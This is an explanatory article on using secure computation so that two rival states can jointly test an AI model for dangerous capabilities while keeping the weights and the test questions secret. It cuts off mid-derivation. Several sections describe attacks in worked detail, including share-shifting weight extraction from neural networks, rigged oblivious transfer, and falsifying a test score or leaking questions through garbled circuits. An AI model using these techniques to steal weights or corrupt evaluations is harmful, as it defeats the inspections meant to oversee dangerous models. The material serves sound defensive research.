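# Semi-honest, covert and malicious security in secure computation between rival states

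## Why would rival states compute on secrets together, and what must they trust?

Secure computation, also called multiparty computation (MPC), is a branch of cryptography that lets several parties compute a result from their private data and learn nothing beyond that result. Andrew Yao introduced the two-party version in 1982 with a puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing how much they have. By 1987 cryptographers had proved that parties who distrust each other can compute any function this way, although the protocols (the rules for exchanging messages) were far too slow for practical use. The first large application came in January 2008, when Danish sugar beet farmers used MPC to hold an auction with secret bids.

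A protocol's guarantees depend on what its designers assume about the participants. Hospitals that pool patient statistics can probably assume that none of them will rewrite the software to spy on the others, but two rival states can assume little about each other.

Suppose State A has trained a powerful AI model. The model is in essence a very long list of numbers, its weights, and anyone who holds a copy of the weights can run it. State B fears that the model would help people build biological weapons, and has written test questions to find out. Both states want to know the score, say the share of questions that the model answers in a dangerous way, and neither wants to give up anything else. Write W for the weights, q₁ to qₙ for the questions, M(W, q) for the model's answer to question q, and g for a grading rule that returns 1 for a dangerous answer and 0 for a harmless one. The two states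 then want to compute

s = (1/n) · [ g(M(W, q₁)) + … + g(M(W, qₙ)) ].

State A supplies W, State B supplies the questions and any answer key needed for grading, and both learn s. Both states know the formula, because they have to agree on what to compute. In practice, State B would therefore learn the model's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers).

State A keeps its weights secret because anyone with a copy has the model, with all its commercial and military uses. State B has reasons to keep its test questions secret too. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and that a developer who has seen the questions can "teach to the test". So neither state can simply send its secrets to the other's servers.

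The United States and China are not yet close to an exercise of this kind. In September 2026 they agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. Detailed thinking about mutual testing comes from researchers.

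### Confidential evaluation in proposals for AI agreements

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, divides verification into two jobs. The inspecting state has to confirm that the other side's declared AI work follows the rules and that no undeclared work exists. Confidential evaluation is part of the first job. Once the inspecting state knows which model the other side has trained, it can test that model, for instance to measure how much it widens access to weapons of mass destruction.

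*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets three conditions for such a test. The tested model must be the one the state actually uses, the weights and the questions must both stay secret, and the test must measure the right thing. Secure computation mainly helps with secrecy. Scher and Thiergart would instead protect secrecy with trusted hardware, a data centre that both sides trust or, failing those, human inspectors. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) also relies on hardware, proposing a special device that would assure both sides that only the final result gets out.

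Trusted hardware usually means a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a sealed-off part of a processor that the operator cannot look into. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, the chip derives a signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. When an enclave starts, the chip encrypts the enclave's memory under a fresh key and signs a short fingerprint, called a hash, of the software inside. State A and State B would each check that the fingerprint matches the software they had agreed on before sending in the weights and the questions.

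Organisations that get on well can already compute on secrets together. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which the nonprofit AVERI tested Google's proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside an enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip. The test prompts, which covered weapons, cyberattacks and other hazards, came from the reserve set of a closed benchmark, AILuminate, and no model had ever processed them. Trask and colleagues put the method's computing overhead at under 5 percent.

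They also acknowledge that the participants had to take some things on trust. An enclave protects its users only if the chip manufacturer and the cloud operator do not collude against them. The lowest layers of chip firmware are closed source. Part of Gemini's code was also proprietary, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect everything that ran next to its prompts. Google owned the model and operated the cloud, and a Google service signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. A nonprofit can accept that arrangement when it is working with a company on a shared project, but State B could hardly accept it from State A.

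Even with a different cloud operator, the states would still have to trust the chip. Baker and colleagues note that in a verification deal between the United States and China, each side may distrust whoever designed and manufactured the other's chips. Such chips have had flaws even without a hostile manufacturer. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this type. Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Harack considers today's enclaves good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, because they were not designed to withstand a great power.

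*Verification for International AI Governance*, a long Oxford study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes an arrangement that depends less on any single chip feature. State A's hardware would produce cryptographic commitments, short strings that fix a piece of data without revealing it. State A would later bring the data to a neutral data centre that both states had built and guarded together. Computers there would check the data against the commitments and run State B's secret tests. The two states would still have to inspect all the hardware involved and monitor it continuously. Inspection is also limited because, according to the study, nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it.

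Secure computation does not require either state to trust the other's chips. Each state runs its half of the protocol on its own machines, and the two exchange only messages. Each must still trust the mathematics, its own copy of the software, and its own computers not to leak.

Secure computation fits this problem well, yet it gets surprisingly little attention in the proposals. The cryptography section of the Oxford study covers encryption, signatures and commitments, but not secure computation. Scher and Thiergart's list of cryptographic ideas also includes zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a claim is true without showing why, but it too omits secure computation. Trask and colleagues use the term for a joint run inside an enclave, whereas cryptographers normally mean a protocol that needs no enclave. The most likely reason for the omission is that such protocols are slow. *Infrastructure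 for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes enclaves as fast but dependent on the hardware vendor. Cryptographic protocols are roughly the opposite, being slower but less dependent on the vendor.

### The ideal model and the basic tools

Cryptographers define security by comparing a real protocol with an imagined run called the ideal model. State A gives its weights W to an incorruptible outsider, and State B gives the outsider its questions. The outsider computes the score s in private, tells both states and forgets everything else. A real protocol is secure if a cheating state gains no more from it than it could in the ideal model. This standard is demanding, but it leaves two gaps. The outsider does not check that W is the model State A really uses, and the definition does not limit how much s reveals. A score on 1,000 questions can take 1,001 values, so it carries at most about 10 bits of information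 per run. Baker and colleagues suggest reducing the output to pass or fail, which carries one bit.

Secret sharing is the simplest way to compute on hidden numbers. Take arithmetic modulo 100, where only the last two digits count, and let State A hold the weight 42. It draws a random number, 67, and sends it to State B as B's share. It keeps 75, because 67 + 75 = 142, which leaves 42. State B learns nothing about the weight from the 67, since A was equally likely to send any number from 0 to 99 whatever the weight. State B splits its own secret, 30, in the same way, sending 81 to State A and keeping 49. Each state then adds the shares it holds. State A gets 75 + 81 = 156, which leaves 56, and State B gets 67 + 49 = 116, which leaves 16. Together 56 and 16 make 72, which is 42 + 30, and neither state has seen the other's number. The states can therefore add shared numbers without communicating.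 Multiplication is harder, because the product of two shared numbers includes terms that multiply one of A's shares by one of B's. An AI model multiplies weights by data billions of times, so most of the work in a protocol goes into those mixed terms and into the steps that are not plain arithmetic.

Oblivious transfer can handle the mixed terms. The sender offers two messages and the receiver picks one, without the sender finding out which or the receiver learning anything about the other. Suppose State A holds the number 42, State B holds a secret bit b, and they want shares of the product 42 · b modulo 100. State A draws a random number, say 10, and offers the messages 10 and 10 + 42 = 52. State B takes the first if b is 0 and the second if b is 1. State A keeps −10, which is 90 modulo 100. If b is 1, the shares 52 and 90 add up to 142, which is 42 modulo 100. If b is 0, the shares 10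 and 90 add up to 100, which is 0 modulo 100. If State B holds a longer number, the states repeat the step for each of its binary digits, doubling State A's number each time.

Yao's garbled circuits suit the parts of a computation that are awkward to express as sums and products, such as finding the larger of two numbers. The states first write the function as a circuit of gates, each of which turns two input bits into one output bit. One state, the garbler, picks two random labels for every wire, one for 0 and one for 1. For each gate, it encrypts the correct output label under each of the four possible pairs of input labels and shuffles the results. The other state, the evaluator, receives the labels for the garbler's input directly and gets those for its own input by oblivious transfer. It can then decrypt exactly one entry per gate, continuing through the circuit until a table translates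 the final labels into bits. The labels it sees before then look random to it. The number of message rounds doesn't depend on the circuit's size, but the garbler has to send encrypted tables for the whole circuit.

Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data. State B could send encrypted questions to State A, which could apply its weights to them without being able to read them and return an encrypted score for State B to decrypt. A survey of privacy technologies, *SoK* (2025), classifies such schemes by what they can compute. Partially homomorphic schemes such as Paillier's handle only one operation, for example addition. Levelled schemes handle any mix of operations up to a depth that the parties fix in advance, and fully homomorphic schemes have no such limit. On its own, the method requires State A to trust State B to report the decrypted score truthfully, and State B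 to trust that State A used the weights at all.

Designers often combine these tools. For example, they may use homomorphic encryption or secret sharing for the large multiplications, and garbled circuits or oblivious transfer for the comparisons in between.

### Majorities and a neutral third party

Much of what a protocol can achieve depends on how many participants might be corrupt, meaning that they work against the others. With an honest majority, more than half of the parties follow the rules, while with a dishonest majority, half or more may be corrupt. Two rival states always fall into the second case, because each needs protection in case the other is corrupt, and the other makes up half of the participants. This is true even if both in fact behave perfectly, because the protocol must protect each state if the other does not.

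In this arrangement, either state can end the computation by no longer sending messages, and the other cannot finish alone because it holds only half of every shared number. A state may even stop just after it learns the score and before its rival does. Secrecy must also rest on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve, because two parties connected only by an ordinary communication line cannot build oblivious transfer without such an assumption.

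A neutral State C that joined as a third computing party would change both points. Suppose the three states split every secret into shares so that any two shares recover it and one reveals nothing. If at most one party is corrupt, the other two can finish the computation even if the third quits. If the parties also have a broadcast channel, which guarantees that everyone sees the same message, such protocols don't need to assume that certain mathematical problems are hard. State C would also see far less than the operators of a neutral data centre might, because it would hold only random-looking shares. In the Oxford proposal, such a centre would bring the true data and the secret tests together in one building.

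Any two shares recover the secret, so State C could pass its shares to State A, which could then read the questions, or to State B, which would then have the weights. This need not disrupt the run or leave any trace in its messages, so the victim might never find out. State C would have to resist bribes and pressure from both rivals and keep their hackers out of its computers for as long as the shares existed. Harack's doubt about whether commercial enclaves could hold off a great power applies to a small country's data centre as well. The rivals could ask for a protocol that stays secure even if two of the three collude, such as one from the SPDZ family, but they would then be assuming a dishonest majority again, and State C's presence would have gained them little. Neutral countries that both sides would trust may exist, but it seems unwise to build a verification scheme on finding one.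 For two states alone, the dishonest majority is the case to plan for.

Cryptographers use three models of how a corrupt state behaves. Semi-honest security protects State A as long as State B follows the protocol and does no more than study the messages it receives. Malicious security protects State A even if State B departs from the protocol in any way, although State B can still stop the run. Covert security leaves State B some chance of cheating successfully but guarantees that State A catches an attempt with at least a set probability, called the deterrence factor ε, which resembles the detection goals of arms control.

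## What does semi-honest security protect, and how could a state exploit it?

A semi-honest State B follows the protocol and can only study its view of the run, which consists of its own questions, the random numbers its computer drew and the messages it received. Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, defines security against such a party by asking whether it could have made up that view on its own. Write Q for State B's list of questions. There must be an efficient program, called a simulator, that gets only Q and the score s and writes a fake view that nobody can tell from the real one:

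( Sim(Q, s), s ) ≈ ( view_B(W, Q), out(W, Q) ).

Here out(W, Q) is the score from the real run. The sign ≈ means that no efficient test can tell the two sides apart, except with an advantage that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/k as the cryptographic key length k grows. A second simulator must do the same for State A, given W and s.

In the earlier secret-sharing example, State A sent State B the random share 67. A simulator can fake that message by drawing a random number from 0 to 99. If State B can fake every message it receives in this way, it learns nothing from the real ones beyond what it could work out from its questions and the score. The output appears on both sides of the formula because the protocol must also compute the right score.

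The guarantee holds equally against a spy who copies State B's records. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell describe semi-honest security as mainly a model of accidental leaks, suitable only for parties who essentially trust each other. The 2008 Danish sugar beet auction used semi-honest security.

Semi-honest security gives no protection against a party that breaks the rules, even slightly. Lindell calls the semi-honest adversary very weak and notes that a party may be able to break some protocols completely just by choosing its random numbers non-randomly.

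### Cheating without leaving a trace

A small deviation can be enough to break a semi-honest protocol. In oblivious transfer, for example, a receiver should get only one of two messages. *Efficient Secure Two-Party Computation* (Orlandi, 2016) presents a simple version in which the receiver sends the sender two public keys. The receiver should know the secret key only for the message it wants, and pick the other public key at random. The sender then encrypts one message under each key. A dishonest receiver generates both public keys from secret keys, so it can read both messages. The sender can't detect this, because a properly generated public key looks just like a random one.

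In the earlier multiplication example, State A offered the messages 10 and 52. If State B reads both, it can subtract 10 from 52 to get 42, which is State A's weight. If the states multiplied every weight this way, State B could take the whole model in one run. Designers can prevent this particular attack with little extra work. The receiver sends a single key, and the sender derives the second from it in a way that ensures nobody can know the secret keys to both.

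Garbled circuits have a weakness that is harder to repair. Suppose the test has 1,000 questions. State A garbles the circuit, and State B evaluates it and reports the number of dangerous answers. The states have agreed on the wiring, but State B cannot see what each gate does, because every gate's table is four random-looking ciphertexts. State A can therefore keep the wiring but replace some of the gates with ones that copy one of their inputs. Those gates carry nine bits of State B's first question to the output, and State A sets the tenth output bit to 0.

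State B fetches its labels and decrypts one entry per gate, as usual. Suppose the final labels translate into 0101101110, which is binary for 366. State B concludes that the model gave 366 dangerous answers and reports this to State A, which now has nine bits of the question. Leaking a 100-character question, at eight bits per character, would take 89 such runs. To make the leak harder to notice, State A could compute the true count and replace only its last three bits with bits of the question, so that the reported count would be off by at most seven.

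The size of the output limits this leak. If the states reduced the result to pass or fail, State A would get at most one bit per run, but it could still choose which bit, or make the circuit always report a pass. If the states swapped roles, State B could garble a circuit that leaked weights. *Don't Eject the Impostor* (Brüggemann, Schick and colleagues, 2024) notes that a protocol can guard against a malicious evaluator fairly simply, by using a stronger oblivious transfer, but that stopping a malicious garbler adds much more overhead. One method is to open some of the garbled circuits and check them.

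Homomorphic encryption has a similar problem if State A lets someone else run its model. Sperling and Kulkarni's *SONNI* considers a server that holds a provider's model and works on a client's encrypted data. The server can encrypt the model's parameters under the client's key and return them in place of the result. The provider cannot read the reply, so it cannot detect the substitution. If the provider could read the replies, it would learn results that only the client should see.

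With secret sharing, a state can falsify the score by changing a single number. Suppose the model gave 72 dangerous answers to 99 questions. State A holds the share 56 and State B holds the share 16, which add up to 72 modulo 100. To learn the result, they exchange shares, but State A subtracts 50 from its share and sends 6 instead of 56. State B adds 6 to 16 and gets 22, while State A receives the correct share from State B and computes the true count of 72. State B has no reason to be suspicious, since State A's real share was just as likely to be 6 as 56.

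Orlandi gives a starker example, a protocol that outputs 1 if a password is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A party with the wrong password can add 1 to its share of the result and log in. Orlandi distinguishes this from entering a different input, which the ideal model allows. Adding 1 to the share is a breach because someone who doesn't know the password couldn't log in reliably by changing their input.

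### Extracting a neural network by shifting shares

A state can also shift shares in the middle of a computation. Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues (2021) used this in *Muse* to steal neural networks from semi-honest protocols in which a server held the model and a client held the input. The attack worked on several well-known systems, including Gazelle, Delphi and CrypTFlow2.

The networks alternate between linear layers, which multiply their inputs by weights and add up the results, and non-linear ones. The usual non-linear step was the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Without the ReLUs, a network would be one large system of linear equations, and anyone with enough inputs and outputs could solve it for the weights. In these protocols the server and the client hold shares of every intermediate value, which lets the client cancel the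 effect of the ReLUs. Suppose a hidden value is −3, which a ReLU would normally turn into 0. If the client first adds 100 to its share, the ReLU receives 97 and leaves it unchanged. The client then subtracts 100 from its share of the result, which restores the −3. The client doesn't need to know the hidden value, as long as the number it adds is large enough to make that value positive.

Lehmkuhl and colleagues' attack needed 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that uses only a model's ordinary inputs and outputs. It also recovered the weights exactly instead of approximately, and worked on much deeper networks.

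Their attack needed the network's numerical score for every class, but *SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022) needs only the name of the winning class. The client first looks for a point at which two classes tie, so that the slightest disturbance changes the answer. It then lowers one hidden positive value before a ReLU and raises the result by the same amount after it. As long as the lowered value stays above 0, the two changes cancel and the tie holds. The tie breaks when the shift reaches the hidden value, so the client learns that value from the size of the shift. On ResNet-18, an image classifier, the attack took fewer than 50 queries per weight on average, with an average error below 0.03 percent.

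These attacks would probably not let State B copy a frontier model from a few test runs. Shifted shares leak information only through the final output, because everything the client receives before then is masked. A model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each contains 1.6 trillion bits, so State B would need at least 160 billion runs to extract them all at 10 bits per score. Faulty oblivious transfer is a greater risk to State A because it leaks the weights through the protocol's own messages, however small the output. The risk to State B is a falsified score, which takes only one run.

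### Protocols that trust the server but not the client

Lehmkuhl and colleagues responded with a compromise called client-malicious security, which assumes that the client may cheat in any way but the server is semi-honest. They had commercial services in mind, where a company runs one server and has a reputation to lose, while its many clients can easily stay anonymous.

The Muse protocol extends Delphi. It attaches an authentication tag to the client's shares in the linear layers, using a key that only the server knows, so the server can detect a shifted share. For the non-linear layers, the server garbles circuits and the client evaluates them. A further step releases the labels for a circuit only if the client's input matches the share it received earlier. Once the preparation was done, Muse ran 1.7 to 2.2 times slower than its semi-honest equivalent. The preparation required about 20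 times as much communication as Delphi's. Overall, Muse was still 13 to 21 times faster than existing protocols secure against malicious clients.

*SIMC 2.0* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) attributes almost 99 percent of Muse's communication to the non-linear layers, where the parties had to compute new tags after every ReLU. *SIMC* (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) avoided resource-intensive multiplications by using the garbled circuit's output labels as encryption keys to deliver the tagged results. It needed 23 to 29 times less communication than Muse and was up to 11.4 times faster. SIMC 2.0 was another 2.3 to 4.3 times faster, partly because its garbled circuit computes only whether a number is positive.

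*CRISP* (Fang, Zheng and Gu, 2026) replaced the garbled circuits with function secret sharing, which splits a function, rather than a number, into two pieces. Fang, Zheng and Gu report up to 94 percent less communication than SIMC. They also warn that SIMC could leak intermediate values if engineers combined it with certain later optimisations, such as garbled circuits reused for several inputs. SIMC's security proof covers only the basic protocol, so even a sound proof may not apply to the software that a state installs.

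Brüggemann and colleagues extended the idea to three parties. In their protocol Socium, a malicious client works with a semi-honest server and a semi-honest helper, and the parties exchange 14 to 60 times less data than in SIMC. In Auxiliator, the helper may cheat, while the client and server are semi-honest. Auxiliator would suit two states that trusted each other more than they trusted the neutral country helping them, which is unusual for rivals.

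Client-malicious protocols would protect State A's weights from State B, but they would give State B little protection because they assume that State A, as the server, follows the rules. A company running the server might follow them to keep its customers, but State A has a strong reason to falsify the score of a dangerous model, and perhaps an equally strong reason to steal the questions. These protocols make sense between rivals only if something outside the protocol keeps State A from cheating.

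### Could guards and inspectors keep both states honest?

Semi-honest security is easiest to justify when both states physically control the machines. Both states would read the source code, compile it together and load it onto machines with no connection except a cable between them. Guards from both sides would watch the machines until the run ended. If neither state could change the software or hardware, neither could carry out the attacks described above, and the states could use the fastest protocols.

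The guards would also have an easier job than in the Oxford study's neutral data centre, where they must stop anyone from reading the computers' memory. With a semi-honest protocol, State A can record everything that happens on its own machine without learning State B's questions, so the guards need to stop the owners from tampering with their machines but not from reading them. With a client-malicious protocol, they would need to prevent tampering only on State A's side.

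Preventing tampering is still difficult. State B's inspectors would have to check the operating system, drivers, firmware and chips of State A's machine as well as the protocol's code. In *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*, Xue, Li and colleagues (2026) consider an easier case, in which each machine has a small protected module that works perfectly. They find that an attacker who controls the rest of one machine can still add errors to shares, reuse random numbers meant for a single run, or swap data after the module has checked it. A signed report on the module's software does not prove that the graphics processor next to it multiplied correctly. They address these attacks by building the checks of a maliciously secure protocol into the module, which they estimate makes a run 2.5 to 3.5 times slower than the semi-honest version. They do not consider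 physical attacks.

Random numbers are even harder to inspect than code. In the oblivious transfer described earlier, the receiver should pick one public key at random. State B could rig its random number generator to supply a public key whose secret key it already knows. The inspected software would then run as written, and State B could still read both messages. Testing the generator's output would not help, because the rigged keys look random. The states could mix random numbers from both sides, but that would mean adding defences against a malicious party, because State B would have to fix its contribution before seeing State A's and prove that it used the mixture.

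Inspection also conflicts with secrecy. State A's machine has to hold the weights, so State B's inspectors must finish before State A loads them. After that, State B must ensure that State A does not tamper with a machine that State B may no longer inspect. After the run, State A will want to destroy the memory, while State B will want to examine the hardware for tampering. They could perhaps agree to remove and destroy the memory chips together and inspect the rest, if they were sure that no other part had stored the weights.

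The states would also have to agree on who supplies the machines. If State A supplies its own, State B has to rule out hidden functions in chips that State A may have designed or altered. If State B supplies State A's machine, the machine could send the weights down the cable. Protocol messages look random, so a rigged machine could disguise encrypted weights as shares, and State A's guards would see nothing unusual. Buying ordinary machines at random in a third country would make targeted tampering harder, but it would not exclude a flaw in every chip of that type. As with enclaves, the states would depend on hardware that neither can fully check.

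## How does malicious security work, and what does the MAC check do?

Malicious security protects State A even if State B replaces the agreed software with its own. The definition still compares the real run with one in the ideal model, but it lets a corrupt state misbehave in both. If State B is corrupt, the ideal run has four steps:

1. State A gives the trusted outsider its weights W, and State B hands over any list of questions Q′ it likes.
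2. The outsider computes the score s from W and Q′ and tells State B.
3. State B tells the outsider to continue or to stop.
4. State A receives s if the outsider continues, and otherwise only a notice that the run has failed.

Let B* be any efficient program that State B might run instead of the agreed one. A protocol has malicious security with abort if, for every B*, there is an efficient simulator that achieves the same in the ideal model:

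( view of B*, output of A ) in the real run ≈ ( simulated view, output of A ) in the ideal run.

Simulation is harder here than in semi-honest security, where the simulator is given State B's questions, because B* might not use the official questions at all. The simulator has to work out from B*'s messages which questions Q′ B* has in effect entered, pass them to the outsider, and generate the rest of the view from the score. If it can always do this, any trick State B tries amounts to choosing some questions and perhaps stopping the run.

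The attacks on semi-honest protocols fail this test. State B cannot read weights through a faulty oblivious transfer, because the outsider never sends it any weights. A corrupt State A cannot turn a count of 72 into 22, because State B gets either the true score for the inputs or no score. But State A can still submit a harmless model instead of W, since the definition allows input substitution, and it can still stop the run when it sees a bad score.

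### Why one state can leave with the score

As Keller (2020) points out in *MP-SPDZ*, no two-party protocol can guarantee a result, because either side can stop communicating. Fairness, the weaker guarantee that either both states learn the score or neither does, is also impossible in general. One state has to send the last message of a run, and it can compute its own result without sending that message. If the other state needs the message to learn the score, the sender can withhold it and keep the score to itself. Otherwise the message is superfluous, and the same problem arises with the one before.

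In 1986, the computer scientist Richard Cleve proved that when two parties toss a coin by exchanging messages over r rounds, one of them can bias the result by an amount of the order of 1/r by quitting at the right moment. At each point, a party has a fallback, the result it would announce if the other went silent. The two fallbacks are independent before the first message, so they agree only half the time, but they have to agree after the last. At least one message must therefore raise their chance of agreeing by an amount of the order of 1/r, which gives a party the opportunity to bias the coin by about that much. Adding rounds makes the bias smaller, but no practical number of rounds makes it negligible. Veldhuizen, Spini and colleagues (2024), in *Extending the Security of SPDZ with Fairness*, cite the general consequence that no protocol can guarantee fairness for every function if half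 or more of the parties may be corrupt, which includes the case of two parties where one may cheat.

If State A sees a bad score first, it can cut the connection and blame a technical fault. State B hasn't accepted a false score or revealed its questions, but it doesn't get the real score.

The states can make this less harmful by choosing who learns the score first. State B is the inspector, so State A could send its share of the score while State B sends nothing. State A would then not know the result when it decided whether to stop. State B could refuse to pass the score on, but that would do less damage to the inspection. State A might still stop early if it expected to fail the inspection, so the agreement would need a rule for failed runs. If every failed run counted against State A, State B could make State A look guilty by disconnecting. Failed runs should also count towards any limit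 on the number of tests, because State B may have learned a score from each of them.

Another approach is gradual release, in which the parties reveal the result little by little so that neither ever knows much more about it than the other. Veldhuizen and colleagues note that such schemes usually build on slower protocols that rely on zero-knowledge proofs. Gradual release also limits a cheat's advantage without removing it. A pass-or-fail result is only one bit, so the states would have to exchange increasingly reliable hints about it.

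A neutral State C would help more, even in a protocol designed for a dishonest majority. In Veldhuizen and colleagues' own protocol, the parties compute s + b instead of the score s, where b is a random mask that none of them knows. They then convert their shares of b so that, with three parties, any two can recover it. If at most one of the three is corrupt, either everyone learns the score or nobody does. If two collude, fairness is lost, but the third party's input stays secret and they still cannot make it accept a false score. The extra overhead is negligible in most applications.

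### Shares that carry a code

The oldest general method for malicious security requires every party to prove in zero knowledge, with each message, that it has followed the rules. *SoK* describes the overhead as high. Opening and checking some of the garbled circuits also adds a lot of overhead, because the garbler has to make and send about 40 circuits to reduce the chance of successful cheating to one in 2⁴⁰, about one in a trillion.

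SPDZ is better suited to the long sums and products in an AI model. *Multiparty Computation from Somewhat Homomorphic Encryption*, by Damgård, Pastro and colleagues, introduced it in 2012. The states compute on shares almost as freely as in a semi-honest protocol, but every shared number carries a message authentication code, or MAC, that exposes tampering. SPDZ works modulo a prime number p, typically at least 64 bits long.

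At the start, the states create a random secret key α. State A holds a share α_A and State B holds a share α_B, and neither knows their sum. For every secret number x in the computation, they hold shares of x itself and shares of its MAC, which is the product αx:

x = x_A + x_B,  αx = γ_A + γ_B,  α = α_A + α_B  (all modulo p).

In this example, p = 101, so every number is replaced by its remainder after division by 101. State A holds the key share 20 and State B holds 17, so the key is α = 37. The secret number x = 5 is split into the shares 60 and 46, which add up to 106 and leave a remainder of 5. Its MAC is 37 · 5 = 185, which leaves 84, and the states hold this as 50 and 34. State A can turn the secret into 6 by changing its share from 60 to 61, but the MAC would then have to increase by α to match, and State A does not know α.

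Neither state can compute a MAC on its own, so State A enters a weight using a random number r for which the states have already prepared shares and a MAC. State B sends its share of r to State A, which then knows r and announces the weight minus r. This difference looks random to State B. Both states add it to their shared r, which gives them a shared weight with a valid MAC. State A is then committed to that weight for the rest of the run, although nothing in this step shows that the weight comes from the right model.

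The states can still add two secret values, x and y, without exchanging messages. Each state adds its shares of x and y and also adds its MAC shares. The resulting MAC is valid because αx + αy = α(x + y). Multiplying by a public number c works the same way. To add a public number c, State A adds c to its share of x, and each state adds c times its key share to its MAC share.

### Multiplication with a Beaver triple

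To multiply two secret numbers, the states use a trick that the cryptographer Donald Beaver published in the early 1990s. Before the run, they prepare shares of three numbers a, b and c, where a and b are random and c = ab. Nobody knows any of the three, and all of them carry MACs. To multiply x by y, the states open two differences, which means that they exchange their shares of them:

d = x − a and e = y − b.

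Since a and b are random and secret, d and e reveal nothing about x and y. The product is

xy = (a + d)(b + e) = c + d·b + e·a + d·e.

On the right-hand side, d and e are public and the states hold shares of a, b and c, so they can compute their shares of xy and of its MAC using only additions and multiplications by public numbers.

Suppose x = 5 and y = 7, and the triple is a = 3, b = 4 and c = 12. The states open d = 2 and e = 3. The formula gives 12 + 2·4 + 3·3 + 2·3 = 35, which is 5 · 7. Neither state sees x, y or their product.

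Each new pair of secrets needs a fresh triple. If the states masked two different weights x and x′ with the same a, anyone could subtract one opened difference from the other and learn x − x′. The computation therefore uses up a large stock of triples.

The number a in a triple is the sum of one share from each state, so it is random as long as one state draws its share honestly and the other cannot adapt its share in response. This removes a weakness of semi-honest protocols, in which a state could break the other's privacy by rigging its own random number generator.

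### Sacrificing one triple to test another

A cheat may have tampered with the triples while the states were preparing them. If c is 13 instead of 12, the product of 5 and 7 comes out as 36. The MAC check does not catch this, because the MAC is valid for 13. The check can only detect changes made to c after the preparation.

The states cannot simply open a triple to check it, because it would no longer be secret. Instead they take a second triple (f, g, h), which should satisfy h = fg, and use it up in testing the first. They draw a random public number t and open u = t·a − f and v = b − g. Then they compute and open

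z = t·c − h − v·f − u·g − u·v.

If both triples are correct, all the terms cancel and z is 0. If c is wrong by Δ and h is wrong by Δ′, then z = t·Δ − Δ′. A cheating party has to choose both errors before it knows t. When Δ is not 0, only one of the p possible values of t makes z equal 0, so a bad triple passes with probability 1/p.

Suppose the faulty value is c = 13, the second triple is f = 2, g = 5 and h = 10, and t is 7. Then u = 21 − 2 = 19 and v = 4 − 5 = −1, so z = 91 − 10 + 2 − 95 + 19 = 7. Because z is not 0, the states stop. With the correct c = 12, the first term would be 84 and z would be 0.

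The second triple cannot be reused, because its numbers have masked those of the first. If the states used g again to hide another secret, the published value of b − g would link that secret to the one hidden by b. The states therefore produce about two triples for each one they use. They can use a single t for all the tests, which lets them run the tests together, and they can do this before entering any weights or questions. As Keller notes, stopping at this stage does not affect the secret data, because the triples do not depend on it.

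### How the MAC check catches a false share

During the run, the states open d and e for every multiplication without checking them. A lie at this point makes later results wrong but reveals nothing, because fresh random numbers mask everything the states open. The states can therefore wait to check these values until just before they open the score.

The MAC check has to test an opened value without revealing α, since a state that knew α could forge any MAC. In the version now in use, each state i takes the opened value x and computes

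σᵢ = γᵢ − αᵢx.

If x is correct, the MAC shares sum to αx and the key shares sum to α, so the σᵢ sum to αx − αx = 0.

In the example modulo 101, both states should see the opened value 5. State A computes 50 − 20 · 5 = −50, which is 51 modulo 101. State B computes 34 − 17 · 5 = −51, which is 50. The two results add up to 101, which is 0 modulo 101, so the check passes.

Suppose State A sends 61 instead of 60. State B adds 46 and gets 107, which is 6 modulo 101. If State A also uses 6, it computes 50 − 20 · 6 = −70, or 31. State B computes 34 − 17 · 6 = −68, or 33. The sum is 64 instead of 0, so the states know that something is wrong.

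State A can also lie in the check. To cancel State B's 33, it would have to send 68, which is its honest 31 plus α, or 37. State A knows its own key share, 20, but not State B's share, 17, which from State A's view is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. Its chance of sending the right number is therefore 1 in 101.

This only works if State A has to choose its number before it sees State B's. If State B sent its 33 first, State A could reply with 68 without knowing α. So each state first sends a commitment, for example a hash of its number joined to a long random string. Once both commitments have arrived, the states reveal their numbers and strings, and each checks that the other's hash matches.

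A failed check also reveals the key to State A. State A knows that it raised the value by 1, so the sum, 64, must equal −α modulo 101, which gives α = 101 − 64 = 37. The states therefore have to abandon the run and discard the key and everything authenticated under it, so State A cannot use the key in a second attempt. State A learns nothing about x, because whether the check fails depends only on the error and the key.

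### Checking billions of values at once

A large computation opens billions of values, and a separate check for each would be wasteful. The states instead combine all opened values x₁ to x_T into one. After the last of them is open, they jointly draw random coefficients r₁ to r_T and compute

x = r₁x₁ + … + r_T x_T.

Each state combines its MAC shares with the same coefficients to get γᵢ. The states then run the check above once, on the combined value. To draw the coefficients, each state commits to a random seed, and then both reveal their seeds. A public formula expands the two seeds into as many coefficients as they need.

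Timing also matters here, because if State A knew in advance that two coefficients would be 2 and 3, it could raise the first value by 3 and lower the second by 2. The combined error would be 2 · 3 − 3 · 2 = 0, and the check would pass.

With coefficients drawn afterwards, a cheat has two ways to escape. Call the errors in the opened values δ₁ to δ_T, and suppose that at least one of them, say δ₁, is not 0. The combined error is

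δ = r₁δ₁ + … + r_Tδ_T.

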